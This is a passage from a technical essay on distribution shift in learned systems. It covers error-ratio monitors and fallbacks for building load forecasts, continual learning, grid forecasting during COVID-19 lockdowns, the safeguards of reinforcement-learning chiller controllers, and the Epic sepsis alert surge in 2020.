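The copied week can serve both as a monitor and as a fallback. Every hour, the building's computer calculates the average error of the learned model over the past seven days and divides it by the average error of the copied week over the same days:

R = (mean absolute error of the model)/(mean absolute error of the simple forecast)

If R rises above 1, the simple forecast replaces the model's. For the frozen XGBoost model at Complex 8, R was 0.42 before the first lockdown and 3.30 during it. Raisch and colleagues score their models of house temperature with a similar ratio, in which the simple forecast is that the temperature will not change.

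Dividing by the simple forecast's error helps avoid alarms that nobody can act on. In a week of erratic weather both forecasts get worse, so R may hardly change, whereas an alarm set at a fixed error level would go off. Like the office team's carbon dioxide alarm, the ratio also works without a list of possible causes.

The window should cover whole weeks because weekends differ from weekdays. A longer window makes false alarms rarer but delays the true ones. To see by how much, suppose that both errors jump from their pre-lockdown averages to their lockdown averages in the first hour of the lockdown. After k hours, the 168-hour window holds k lockdown hours and 168 − k ordinary ones, so R passes 1 when

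188.56k + 19.12(168 − k) > 57.21k + 45.26(168 − k)

which gives k > 168 × 26.14/157.49, or about 28 hours. If meter readings arrive a day late, the delay is 52 hours.

### What the switch would have saved

The first lockdown lasted 69 days, or 1,656 hours. An ideal switch, made in the first hour, would have cut the average forecasting error by 70 percent, from 188.56 to 57.21 kWh. That is a reduction of 131.35 kWh an hour, or about 217,500 kWh over the whole lockdown, in forecasting error rather than in the electricity the building used. A delay of 52 hours would have forgone 52 × 131.35, or about 6,800 kWh, of that reduction and kept 97 percent of it. Even a monitor that took a full week would have kept about 90 percent.

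The 28-hour estimate is too optimistic because errors do not jump immediately to their averages. During the first week of a lockdown, the simple forecast copies the load from a normal week, so it may be nearly as wrong as the frozen model, and R may not pass 1 until the second week. This delay does little harm, since switching gains little while both forecasts are equally wrong. If the whole saving came after the first week, it would be about 146 kWh an hour, and switching one day into the second week would lose only 3,500 kWh of that saving.

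Copying the previous week's load is close to useless for a short closure. If a building shuts for three days, the copy predicts normal load during the closure and low load a week later, when everybody is back. The operator therefore needs a second alarm, such as one that goes off when the model's error over 24 hours exceeds three times its usual level, and another fallback, such as the load of a typical Sunday. A person who knows why the building is empty can choose between the two fallbacks.

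Switching back to the learned model needs its own rule. The model should keep making forecasts in the background so that the monitor can continue to score them. A reasonable rule is to switch back when the model's error over the past 14 days is at least 20 percent below that of the simple forecast. The longer window and the margin prevent the system from flipping between two forecasts of similar quality, but they also slow the return. If conditions at Complex 8 had gone back to normal overnight, the delay would have been about 300 hours, or twelve and a half days, by the same kind of calculation as before. But each hour of delay in switching back adds only 26 kWh of error, compared with 131 kWh when switching away, so the rule for switching back can be more cautious.

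Under this rule, the frozen XGBoost model would probably not have returned to use in 2020, because its average error in every later period was more than twice that of the copied week. At Complex 9, a frozen N-BEATS model had an error of 5.47 kWh before the first lockdown, 25.73 during it, 11.18 between the lockdowns, 22.39 during the second and 8.39 afterwards. It became much more accurate each time the city reopened, but it never regained its original accuracy. An operator who waited for the error to return to 5.47 would not have used the model again in any of these periods, so the model should be compared with whatever the simple forecast achieves at the time.

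### Online learning, continual learning and forgetting

Even the ideal switch would have left an error almost five times FSNet's. A fallback limits the errors from a model that no longer fits the data, while updating the model can make it fit again.

In online learning, a model makes a small correction after each new reading. If θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ for its error on the latest reading, the usual step is

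θ ← θ − η ∇ℓ(θ)

where the gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Ten weeks of such steps in an empty building can erase what the model had learned about a full one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning is online learning with some protection against it. One common protection is experience replay, which stores old examples and mixes them into the new training steps.

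FSNet (Fast and Slow Network), introduced in *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2022), stores past corrections to the model instead of past examples. *Continually learning out-of-distribution spatiotemporal data for robust energy forecasting* explains that each layer of the network has a small adaptor, which turns a running average of recent gradients into corrections for that layer. FSNet also keeps a second running average that follows the latest readings more closely. When the two averages point in nearly opposite directions (a cosine below −0.7), the load pattern has probably changed, so FSNet searches its memory for corrections that suited similar patterns and blends them with the current ones. In principle, this lets a model reuse what it learned in one reopening when the next one comes.

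The same paper tests how much the memory improves day-ahead forecasts for four of the complexes. At one of them, a frozen network had a scaled error of 0.42 after the start of the first lockdown. Plain online learning reduced this to 0.18, experience replay to 0.16 and FSNet to 0.14. The methods ranked in the same order at the other three complexes. Most of the improvement came from updating the network at all, and protection against forgetting added a smaller amount.

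Updating can also fail to help. At Complex 8, Prabowo and colleagues tested a simple linear model with and without hourly updates, and the errors were identical to two decimal places. They had tuned the step size for the updates on one month of pre-pandemic data. Very small steps work best in a quiet month, which may explain why the updates made no difference later. At Complex 1, the linear model without updates beat FSNet in every period except the second lockdown, and its error rose only from 8.04 to 8.76 kWh in the first. Such a model calculates each forecast from the latest loads, so its forecasts can fall when the load falls even though its parameters stay the same.

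More recent work is mostly about which past data to use when updating a model. Raisch and colleagues updated their models of simulated houses every month with the new month's data plus three months from around the same time a year earlier. In simulations where occupants changed or owners renovated, this cut the error by 34.9 percent compared with a model that was never updated. Without such changes it still cut the error by 28.1 percent, so most of the benefit came from ordinary additional data. They also propose a variant that discards all data from before a known event, which suits a lasting change such as new insulation but not a two-week closure.

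He, Uhrweiller and Sick (2026), in *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting*, tested six continual-learning methods on real power data and found that models could adapt and retain earlier knowledge without a large store of old records. *A Model-Agnostic Correction Framework for Short-Term Building Load Forecasting* (2026) describes a method that corrects a model's forecast by retrieving similar past cases. This should work well for a second lockdown but less well for a first, because there would be no similar cases to retrieve.

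### Learning from a stuck meter or a passing event

An online learning model updates on every reading, including misleading ones. Complex 4 used an average of 223 kWh an hour, but its records contain at least one hour of exactly zero. That could be a power cut or a dead meter, and in either case the model shifts its forecasts towards zero. Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025) point out in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting without Information Leakage* that FSNet does not explicitly detect a change of conditions before adapting. They also warn that a model with little feedback may overfit to noise or anomalies in recent data.

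The error-based monitor does not protect against this. If a meter sticks at 100 kWh, an updated model soon forecasts its readings almost perfectly, and after a week so does a forecast copied from the previous week. Both errors fall towards zero while the real load goes unrecorded. As with the carbon dioxide sensor in the imaginary office, only a second source, such as individual tenants' meters or the supplier's own reading, can expose the fault. The system should also skip the update when a reading is physically impossible or has not changed for several hours.

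Accurate readings from a temporary event also cause problems. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) notes that online adaptation can be unreliable in extreme events because informative examples are scarce, the true values may arrive late and rapid updates can be unstable. *Prepared for the Unknown*, a 2025 study of forecasts for computing capacity, compared monthly retraining with retraining only when a detector signalled a change. Accuracy was mostly similar and the detector saved time, but the researchers are considering treating series with short, sudden changes separately.

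Under the office team's table, retraining after a closure waited until someone entered the cause, which seems to conflict with the good results of hourly updates in Melbourne. A forecasting system can do both by updating one copy of the model immediately and keeping another from before the change. The monitor can score both copies alongside the simple forecast. When the tenants return from holiday, the old copy will start to forecast more accurately than the updated one. This is harder with controllers, because their decisions affect the data they learn from.

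### Why lockdowns were often easier to forecast

At nine of the 13 complexes, the best model for that complex had its highest error before the first lockdown. The paper's text lists the exceptions as Complexes 1, 6, 8 and 13, but its figures indicate 1, 5, 8 and 12. At seven of the 13, the best model's error was lowest during the second lockdown. At Complex 7, for example, FSNet's error fell from 10.21 kWh before the pandemic to 5.69 in the first lockdown and 4.08 in the second.

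Prabowo and colleagues attribute this to smaller swings in load during lockdowns. An empty office uses much the same electricity from one day to the next, so a model that has adjusted to the new level makes only small errors. I suspect two less interesting effects also contribute. Errors in kWh tend to shrink when the load shrinks, even if the forecast is no better in percentage terms. And the period before the lockdown includes the months when the updated models had the least data to learn from.

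A condition can be far outside the training data and still be easy to forecast. The strangest conditions may need the least complicated models, at least after the first few days.

### Weak points in the Melbourne figures

Three months is very little training data. A model frozen at the end of March has no winter data, so some of its later errors would have occurred without the pandemic. In the four-complex study, plain online learning cut the error at one complex from 0.37 to 0.21 even before the lockdown. A frozen model trained on two full years would be more accurate, so updating it would help less.

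The researchers also clipped every forecast to the range between the lowest and highest loads of the period. This is impossible in real operation, because the highest load of a lockdown is known only when it ends. Since the true load always lies inside that range, clipping can reduce an error but never increase one. All the learned models may therefore look more accurate than they would have been in use, especially those whose forecasts fell furthest outside the range.

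FSNet's advantage may also be somewhat inflated. Lau and colleagues show that the usual test of such models, including the one in the original FSNet work, scores forecasts partly on readings that the model has already used for updates. With a 24-hour forecast, this would be true of 23 of every 24 scored values. Prabowo and colleagues do not state how far ahead their forecasts reach, so it is hard to tell how much this affects their results. *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2024) stresses that the full error of a real day-ahead forecast is known only a day later, which delays every update by a day.

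The strangest result is the frozen XGBoost model's error of 189 kWh at Complex 8, which used 160 kWh in an average hour. A forecast of zero for every hour has an average error equal to the average load, so if the load had fallen during the lockdown, forecasting zero would have beaten XGBoost. More likely, the load rose. Decision trees cannot forecast far above the highest load in their training data, and the frozen models that can, such as the linear one and N-BEATS, had about half the error or less. Prabowo and colleagues do not discuss this, and a fault in the frozen runs is also possible. If the load did rise, perhaps because a new tenant or another meter joined the complex, the lockdown may not have been the main cause. The monitor would still have switched, but the example would be weaker evidence about the effects of lockdowns.

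### The French and Portuguese grids

Forecasts for national grids, where models can train on much longer records, provide a check on these results. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, trained a model on French data from 2012 to August 2019. The model adds up separate effects for temperature, time of year, day of the week and recent load, and the French electricity company EDF uses this type of model as its main forecasting tool. Its average error was 1.39 percent before the lockdown, 4.83 percent in the first month and 3.12 percent in the following weeks. Without updates, even a model trained on seven and a half years of data had its error rise by a factor of three and a half, though this was less than the nearly tenfold rise for XGBoost at Complex 8.

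One of their remedies keeps the learned effects but lets the weight on each of them drift:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + noise with covariance Q

A larger Q makes each new reading change the weights more. A fixed Q, tuned on ordinary years, gave an error of 3.66 percent in the first month. Obst and colleagues then added one fact, the date the lockdown began (16 March), and raised Q sharply on that date. This reduced the error by a quarter, to 2.73 percent.

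Italy had locked down a week before France. Obst and colleagues measured how the parameters of an Italian model changed in the first days of lockdown, scaled the changes to the size of French demand and added them to the French model. On the first two days of the French lockdown, when there was little French data to learn from, this gave a root-mean-square error of 1,984 megawatts, against 3,005 for the unadjusted model. But Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand, and from mid-April the model with Italian corrections had an error of 6.09 percent, about twice that of the uncorrected model. Further training on French data reduced the error to 1.72 percent. Data from another building's closure could help adjust an office's model in the same way, provided that designers drop the borrowed correction once local data arrive.

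They also combined 12 forecasts, giving more weight to those that had recently been more accurate, which is a gradual version of the switch described above. (*Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) similarly blends a large fixed model with a simple one that keeps learning.) One of the 12 treated every day as a Saturday. On its own it was worse than the unadjusted model, with an error of 6.09 percent in the first month. But it forecast too little demand while the others forecast too much, and including it cut the combined error from 3.01 to 2.54 percent. A designer who lists empty weekdays as a possible deviation could prepare such a forecast years ahead.

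In Portugal, the most accurate models lost the most accuracy in 2020. *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (Pelekis, Schoinas and colleagues, 2023) compares three neural networks on the national load. N-BEATS did best in 2019, with an error of 2.00 percent, and a temporal convolutional network did worst, with 2.24 percent. When the researchers retrained the networks on data up to 2018 and tested them on 2020, the errors of N-BEATS rose markedly in spring, while the convolutional network lost much less accuracy. The researchers suggest that the convolutional network had fitted the old patterns less closely, so it was less affected when they changed. They recommend the convolutional network to operators who cannot monitor and retrain constantly, and N-BEATS to those who can.

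## Google and Trane's learning controllers for cooling plants

A learned controller turns its predictions into commands every few minutes, whereas a wrong forecast of a building's electricity use does no harm until somebody acts on it. The controller's designers therefore need safeguards that work before a command reaches the equipment, as well as monitors that respond afterwards. Google has published accounts of two such controllers. One cools its own data centres, and the other ran at two commercial sites in a joint project with Trane, which supplies building management systems.

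### The safeguards in Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. The operators learned from it, but applying the recommendations by hand took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a successor that applies the settings itself. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system then picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that meet a set of safety limits.

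Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, some of which apply before a command takes effect. The system estimates its uncertainty about every candidate command and drops those with low confidence. It checks the command it selects against limits the operators wrote, and the data centre's local control system then checks the command against its own limits. Other safeguards apply while the plant runs. Software continuously monitors the plant for broken limits and, if it finds one, moves the plant to a neutral state gradually, to avoid sudden changes. The operators can also leave AI control at any time, and the older on-site rules take over.

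The local check does not depend on the learned model, so its limits still apply if the networks in the cloud go badly wrong. But neither check can catch a command that is within the limits and wrong for that day.

Google also accepted smaller savings by confining the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used. Savings still grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. These are the company's own figures, and Gamble and Gao do not report how often any of the safeguards were used.

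### Why a commercial building is harder

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the data-centre algorithm to two chiller plants. One cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In a chiller plant, refrigeration machines called chillers cool water that is piped to a building's air handlers, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors.

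A data centre needs a fairly steady amount of cooling, while a commercial building's load changes often with the number of people inside. The new controller also had to run several chillers at once, which meant many more possible commands and more limits. It had little to learn from because there was no accurate simulator of either plant, the records covered less than a year, and each day of operation added only about 300 examples. The facility managers expected it to perform as well as the existing rules within a few weeks.

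In the companion paper *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Chervonyi, Dutta and much of the same team explain why live plants produce poor training data. A controller that might overheat a critical facility has to explore cautiously. Its data therefore vary little and leave out conditions that a designer would like it to have seen, so what it learns does not hold up well under different weather or equipment conditions.

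### How the controller chooses a command

Each decision starts from 50 sensor readings, which Luo and colleagues selected from 176. Each command sets 12 values, such as the water temperature for each chiller, the flow through the condenser pumps and the number of cooling towers in use. Even with four options for each continuous setting, there would be about 10 million combinations. The software builds the combinations one setting at a time and discards any that break a limit on commands, which leaves about 100,000 candidates. Most of these are close to the previous command. The system then has about a minute to choose one.

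Each candidate goes, together with the 50 readings, into an ensemble of ten neural networks. Every network makes 25 predictions for the next 15 minutes. One is energy use, and the other 24 are the highest or lowest values that certain sensor readings will reach. The networks have the same design, but they start from different random weights and receive the training data in a different order, so their predictions differ somewhat. If μ is the mean of the ten predictions for a reading, σ their standard deviation and u the upper limit for that reading, a candidate survives only if

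μ + ασ ≤ u

Luo and colleagues set α to 1. Greater disagreement among the networks means that the predicted value has to stay further from the limit.

From the remaining candidates, the controller normally chooses the one with the lowest predicted energy use plus one standard deviation. In 5 percent of decisions, or about 14 times a day, it explores by choosing at random, with better odds for candidates that have a low predicted energy use minus one standard deviation. This favours uncertain predictions and produces data about settings that the plant has rarely used. These candidates must also pass the test on sensor readings, so the controller deliberately risks using more energy when it explores, but does not deliberately risk temperature problems. The networks retrain every day.

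One limit in the trials was 45 °F (7.2 °C) for the chilled water leaving the plant. The predictions in this example are invented. For candidate A, the ten networks predict peaks between 44.2 and 44.6 °F, with a mean of 44.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean plus the standard deviation is 44.5, so A passes. Candidate B has the same mean, but its predictions run from 43.2 to 45.6 °F, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The sum is 45.1, so the controller rejects B. If α, the weight on the standard deviation, were 0.5 instead of 1, B would also pass.

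Now suppose candidate C also passes. The networks predict that A will use 610 kW, with a standard deviation of 5, and that C will use 600 kW, with a standard deviation of 20. The controller normally adds the standard deviation to the prediction and chooses A, because 615 is less than 620. When it explores, it subtracts the standard deviation instead, which gives A a score of 605 and C a score of 580, so C becomes the likelier choice.

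Setting α to 1 is only moderately cautious. If the prediction errors followed a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a command exactly at the threshold would break the limit about one time in six. That rate may be acceptable when the chilled water is only slightly too warm for a few minutes, and Luo and colleagues say that small violations were permissible. The rate would be far too high for a limit that protects people from injury.

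### Limits on commands and limits on results

Luo and colleagues worked with 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. An action constraint limits a command. For example, the water temperature that the controller requests from a chiller must lie between 40 and 52 °F. The software sets the command itself, so it can enforce this limit even if every prediction is wrong. An observation constraint limits a future sensor reading, such as the actual temperature of the water. It holds only if the predictions are right, and the weather and the slow effects of earlier commands can make them wrong.

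An action constraint guarantees only that the controller's commands stay within set limits. A request for 45 °F water can comply even if the water comes out at a different temperature. To guarantee the result, a designer has to find a range of commands that is safe under every condition the plant might face. This usually means giving up some savings, as Google did in its data centres.

The limits were hard to write down. The facility managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but neither they nor the engineers could list every limit beforehand. Nobody had ever asked the managers to state one mathematically. One temperature limit combined six other quantities, some of which could change over time, in nested minimums and maximums.

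The team noticed some of the mistakes because no candidate passed all the tests. It found others by comparing the controller's decisions with those of the existing rules, which sometimes called for an action that the new limits forbade. In both cases the limits were too strict. Neither sign would appear if a limit were missing, because the controller would have more candidates and possibly larger savings. Someone who knows the plant would have to notice that a command looked wrong, so it helps that both the developers and Trane could switch the controller off simply because they were uncomfortable with its recommendations.

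### Ten networks can agree and still be wrong

Suppose the true value of a reading will be y. Each network's prediction can be written as

fᵢ = y + b + eᵢ

where b is an error that all ten networks share and eᵢ is the error of network i alone. The standard deviation of the predictions depends only on the eᵢ. The shared error b shifts all ten predictions equally and leaves the spread unchanged, so adding another ten networks with the same error would not reveal it. All ten networks in this controller had the same inputs and the same training records, and anything missing from those is likely to end up in b.

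The trials include a likely example of such an error. Each chiller had its own thermometer, and the common pipe they fed had another. One chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the pipe's, so when the controller requested 45 °F, the water measured 43 °F in the pipe. The limit of 45 °F applied to the pipe. The networks learned the difference from the data, and the controller requested 47 °F, which gave 45 °F in the pipe and saved energy.

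Luo and colleagues reasonably count this among the controller's improvements, but it made the controller dependent on a faulty thermometer. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, a request for 47 °F would produce water at 47 °F, which would be a case of concept shift. All ten networks would probably still predict about 45 °F, with little disagreement, because they had seen that request many times. Recalibrations did make readings jump at the plants, although Luo and colleagues do not report that any led to a violation. The thermometer in the pipe would show the problem within minutes, but daily retraining would at first add only a few hundred new examples to thousands of old ones.

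The networks in an ensemble do not always disagree more as conditions move away from the training data, though designers often expect them to. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that replace slow engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble does not explicitly compare new inputs with the training inputs. If its members have converged to similar solutions, the estimated uncertainty will be small even when their shared prediction is wrong. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested the designers' expectation on large image classifiers and found that it did not hold. Ensembles still detected unfamiliar images better than single networks did, which the paper attributes to members making different detection errors.

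This is a reason for designers to test the safeguard, but it does not show that the safeguard failed at Luo's sites, because image classifiers are very different from models of a chiller plant with 62 inputs. A designer could leave the hottest week out of the training data and see whether σ rises when the networks predict that week. If σ hardly changes, the controller needs a separate check on how far its inputs are from the training data.

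### Models that ignored the controller's own commands

The historical data were recorded while the plants ran on their existing rules, which trade engineers call the sequence of operations. Because the rules were fixed, many settings had the same value throughout the records. Networks trained on these data often learned to predict energy use from the sensor readings alone, without using the commands. Their average error was low because the commands had hardly varied. But they were useless for control, which requires predicting what would happen under a different command.

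An ensemble does not protect against this. If none of the ten networks' predictions depend on the command, all 100,000 candidates get the same predictions, and the test on sensor readings passes all of them or none. The office team considered people, sensors and weather when it listed what had stayed constant in its records, but it should also have included the previous controller's settings.

Luo and colleagues found the fault with what they call unit tests. In each test, they changed one setting in the data recorded at a single moment and compared the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons (700 kW of cooling) but less at 800 tons. They combined tests of a few dozen such relationships into one score, which became the main basis for deciding whether to install a new model.

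To improve that score, the team gave the networks fewer inputs and divided the predictions among separate sub-networks, each with its own inputs. They accepted these changes even when the ordinary prediction error got worse. The networks still failed to capture how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use, so the team tried training them only on data collected while the learned controller was running. This meant discarding the data collected under the old rules, which was about ten times larger than what they kept.

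Ali had a related problem with the hotel controller described earlier. Its first version learned in a simulator built from the hotel's records, which showed that valves tended to be open when rooms were hot. For some rooms, the simulator reproduced that correlation instead of the cooling effect of opening a valve. Ali eventually dropped the simulator.

### The trials and the way back to the rules

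At each site, the learned controller and the existing rules alternated daily for about three months. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load, and excluded the two hours after each switch. The learned controller used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. It met the observation constraints about as well as the rules did, although some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. Engineers had tuned the rules before the trials, so the savings at an average plant might be larger.

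The savings were greatest in cool weather and at low load. When it was hot and the load was high, the equipment ran near capacity, which left less to optimise. The savings also grew over time at one site. Luo and colleagues suggest better models, software fixes and more favourable autumn weather as possible reasons, but the trial could not separate their effects.

The rules ran the plant by default, and the learned controller took over only after an operator at the plant flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if a constraint violation exceeded a tolerable amount, or if the controller produced no command because of a bug or conflicting limits. Only a person could turn the learned controller back on. The error-based switch for the Melbourne forecasts could return to the learned model by itself, but a plant operator has more reason to find the cause first. While the operator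 investigates, the plant forgoes only the learned controller's extra savings, roughly a tenth of its energy use.

Alternating daily between the learned controller and the old rules also tested the fallback, because the rules ran every second day and people would have noticed if they had stopped working. A permanent installation lacks this regular test. After several years of learned control, the old rules may no longer suit the equipment, and operators may not find out until they need them. Running the plant on the rules for a day each month could reveal the problem earlier.

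The savings figures exclude the first two hours after each handover, so they are of little use for judging the handover itself. Scheduled handovers also differed from an emergency handover, in which the water would already be too warm and the load still rising.

### No test of a sudden change of use

Luo and colleagues describe no test in which either site abruptly emptied, filled up or changed its use. The trials took place between seasons, so they covered a range of weather. But because the controllers alternated daily for three months, the learned one ran for only about 45 days. If 1.5 percent of days are of a new kind, the rate estimated for the imaginary office, the chance that none would occur in 45 days is about one half.

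People affect a chiller plant mostly through the heat that reaches the chilled water. If the shops closed on a weekday, the load would probably fall to a level the plant already handled at night, and the controller performed best at low load. Low load on a hot afternoon might be new, but the likely effect is wasted energy.

A sudden crowd is more dangerous because the plant may be unable to restart a chiller in time. To protect the chillers, one constraint prevents them from turning on and off more than once every two hours, so switching one off is safe only if the others can carry the load for the next two hours. Because the networks predict only 15 minutes ahead, Luo and colleagues left the number of chillers to hand-written rules based on expert knowledge and past data. If those rules switched off a chiller on a quiet morning and a large event started half an hour later, the learned part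 could adjust temperatures and flows but could not supply the missing capacity. The designer would need to make the rules account for planned events, or let the fallback restart a chiller early and accept the wear.

A simulator is the obvious place to try this. Chervonyi and colleagues built one for a cooling plant, along with a framework that lets researchers combine it with different scenarios, constraints and sensor noise. A list of deviations would be a sensible source for the scenarios, which researchers still have to choose.

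### Field tests in 2025 and 2026

Trials as long as Luo's are uncommon. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers that report 206 tests in real buildings. Only 16 of the papers tested reinforcement learning. Most of the others tested model predictive control, which uses a model of the building to plan several hours ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Of the commercial tests with a stated length, 46 percent lasted less than a week and 27 percent lasted a month or more. If each day has a 1.5 percent chance of being a new kind of day, a one-week test has a 90 percent chance of including none.

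Khabbazi and colleagues consider 71 percent of the papers potentially unreliable because their tests compared the new controller with a simulation, covered only a small part of a building or ran for less than a week. In the remaining commercial tests, the average energy saving, weighted by the length of each test, was 15 percent. Luo's savings of 9 and 13 percent are below that average, which makes them easier to believe.

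Testing a controller in only part of a building can exaggerate its savings, as Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) explain in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*. They simulated five cold days in a building where an advanced controller ran a quarter of the floor area and let it get cooler. Heating that part cost $1.83 less, but heat flowed in from the rest of the building, whose heating cost $1.21 more, so the real saving was 62 cents. The same flow of heat can hide a controller's mistakes. If the controller heats one room too little, the conventionally heated rooms next door keep that room from getting as cold as it otherwise would, so the trial makes the controller look safer than it would be running the whole building.

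*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed of the recent trials, in which a learning controller ran the heat pump in an occupied Indiana house for a month in early 2025. The heat pump used 20.9 percent less energy than it did with a constant temperature setting, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.6 to 38.3 percent. Much of the saving came from keeping the house colder. After adjusting for indoor temperature, the saving was 8 percent, compared with 11 percent for model predictive control.

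The occupants reported discomfort three times on a survey form. The first report came on the second day, when the controller let the house get cold before it adapted. On the other two occasions the house was at 18 °C, exactly the temperature the occupants had requested for that time, so checking whether the controller met its target could not have revealed their discomfort.

The controller's learned model also drifted, ending up with a negative value for the area through which sunlight warms the house, which implies that sunshine cools it. Mulayim and colleagues suggest this happened because the controller never varied its commands in order to learn, and because it could not set the heating power directly. It planned a power level but could only send the thermostat a temperature, and the resulting power was sometimes very different. Most of the training data also came from a constant temperature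 setting, much like the fixed settings in Luo's records.

Ali's hotel controller avoids part of this by learning from the commands that the equipment actually carried out. It also has fixed limits around the learned part. No command may move a valve by more than 10 percentage points every five minutes, and control returns to the building's own system if the measured rate of violations reaches 60 percent. The first limit prevents wild swings, but a valve then needs at least 50 minutes to go from closed to fully open, which is slow if a ballroom suddenly fills. Whether this matters in practice is still unknown, because the controller has so far run only in shadow mode, on 104 units, with its commands recorded but not carried out. Ali claims no measured effect on comfort or energy use.

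## A hospital sepsis alert when the patients changed

Doctors and nurses who receive a sepsis warning may wait hours or days to learn whether it was right, whereas the operators of a chiller plant can see within minutes whether the water is too warm. By then they have often treated the patient, which can change the outcome. A hospital therefore needs ways to monitor the warning system before anyone knows the outcome. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals use, is a well-documented example. Epic Systems, which makes the model, also supplies those hospitals' patient record software.

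### From a patient's record to an alert

Sepsis is hard to recognise early because its common signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, also occur in other illnesses, as the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute points out in *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. The first version of Epic's model, released in 2018, is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results to get a sum z, and converts z into a probability:

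p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The model's inputs include demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024). Epic set the weights using pooled records from three healthcare organisations. The University of Michigan was not one of them, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

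The software recalculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 or 20 minutes. Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan hospital's committee on clinical AI, explains in University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score reflects the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic suggested one between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6. Taken literally, a score of 6 means that 94 of 100 such patients will not develop sepsis in that time, so a hospital with this threshold accepts many false alarms from the start. In the two Houston emergency departments that Ostermayer and colleagues studied, the alert was a pop-up that interrupted any doctor or nurse who opened the patient's chart.

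Antibiotics are among the inputs, so the score can rise because a doctor already suspects an infection.

### The pause in Michigan and the count at 24 hospitals

The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported too many alerts, and Singh says the levels "felt untenable".

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the alerts in four health systems, based in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. They used scores from 3 November 2019 to 25 April 2020 and aligned each hospital's data by the week of its first COVID-19 case. They applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

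| Week starting | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fifth, the number of patients fell by 35 percent and the number of alerts rose by 43 percent. The share of patients with an alert rose at most of the larger hospitals, but the change varied more among the smaller ones.

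The share of patients with alerts rose partly because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and patients who come in for a planned operation are usually less ill than the rest. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would be spread over 6,634 patients, which gives 14 percent. The drop in patients can therefore explain a rise from 9 to 14 percent at most. It cannot explain the 410 extra alerts a day, which must have come from patients with higher scores than hospitals usually saw.

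### Two explanations for the extra alerts

In the letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues call the Michigan alerts spurious. They argue that the pandemic "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". On this account, the hospital experienced concept shift, because the same temperature and pulse that had pointed to a bacterial infection in 2019 now often came from a virus. The antibiotics input may have made matters worse. If doctors gave antibiotics to feverish patients as a precaution, that alone would have raised the scores.

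The other explanation is that the patients were sicker and the alerts were often right. More than a quarter of the patients admitted in the first wave died or had to move to intensive care, according to research that Wong, Cao and colleagues cite. If this explanation is right, the mix of inputs changed, but a given score still indicated the same likelihood of sepsis.

Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so they leave the question open. The letter gives no accuracy figures for the period either, so the word "spurious" seems to rest on the judgement of people at the hospital. Their judgement is some evidence, but a nurse with too many alerts would complain under either explanation. Even correct alerts may have been of limited use, because hospitals had designed much of their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis.

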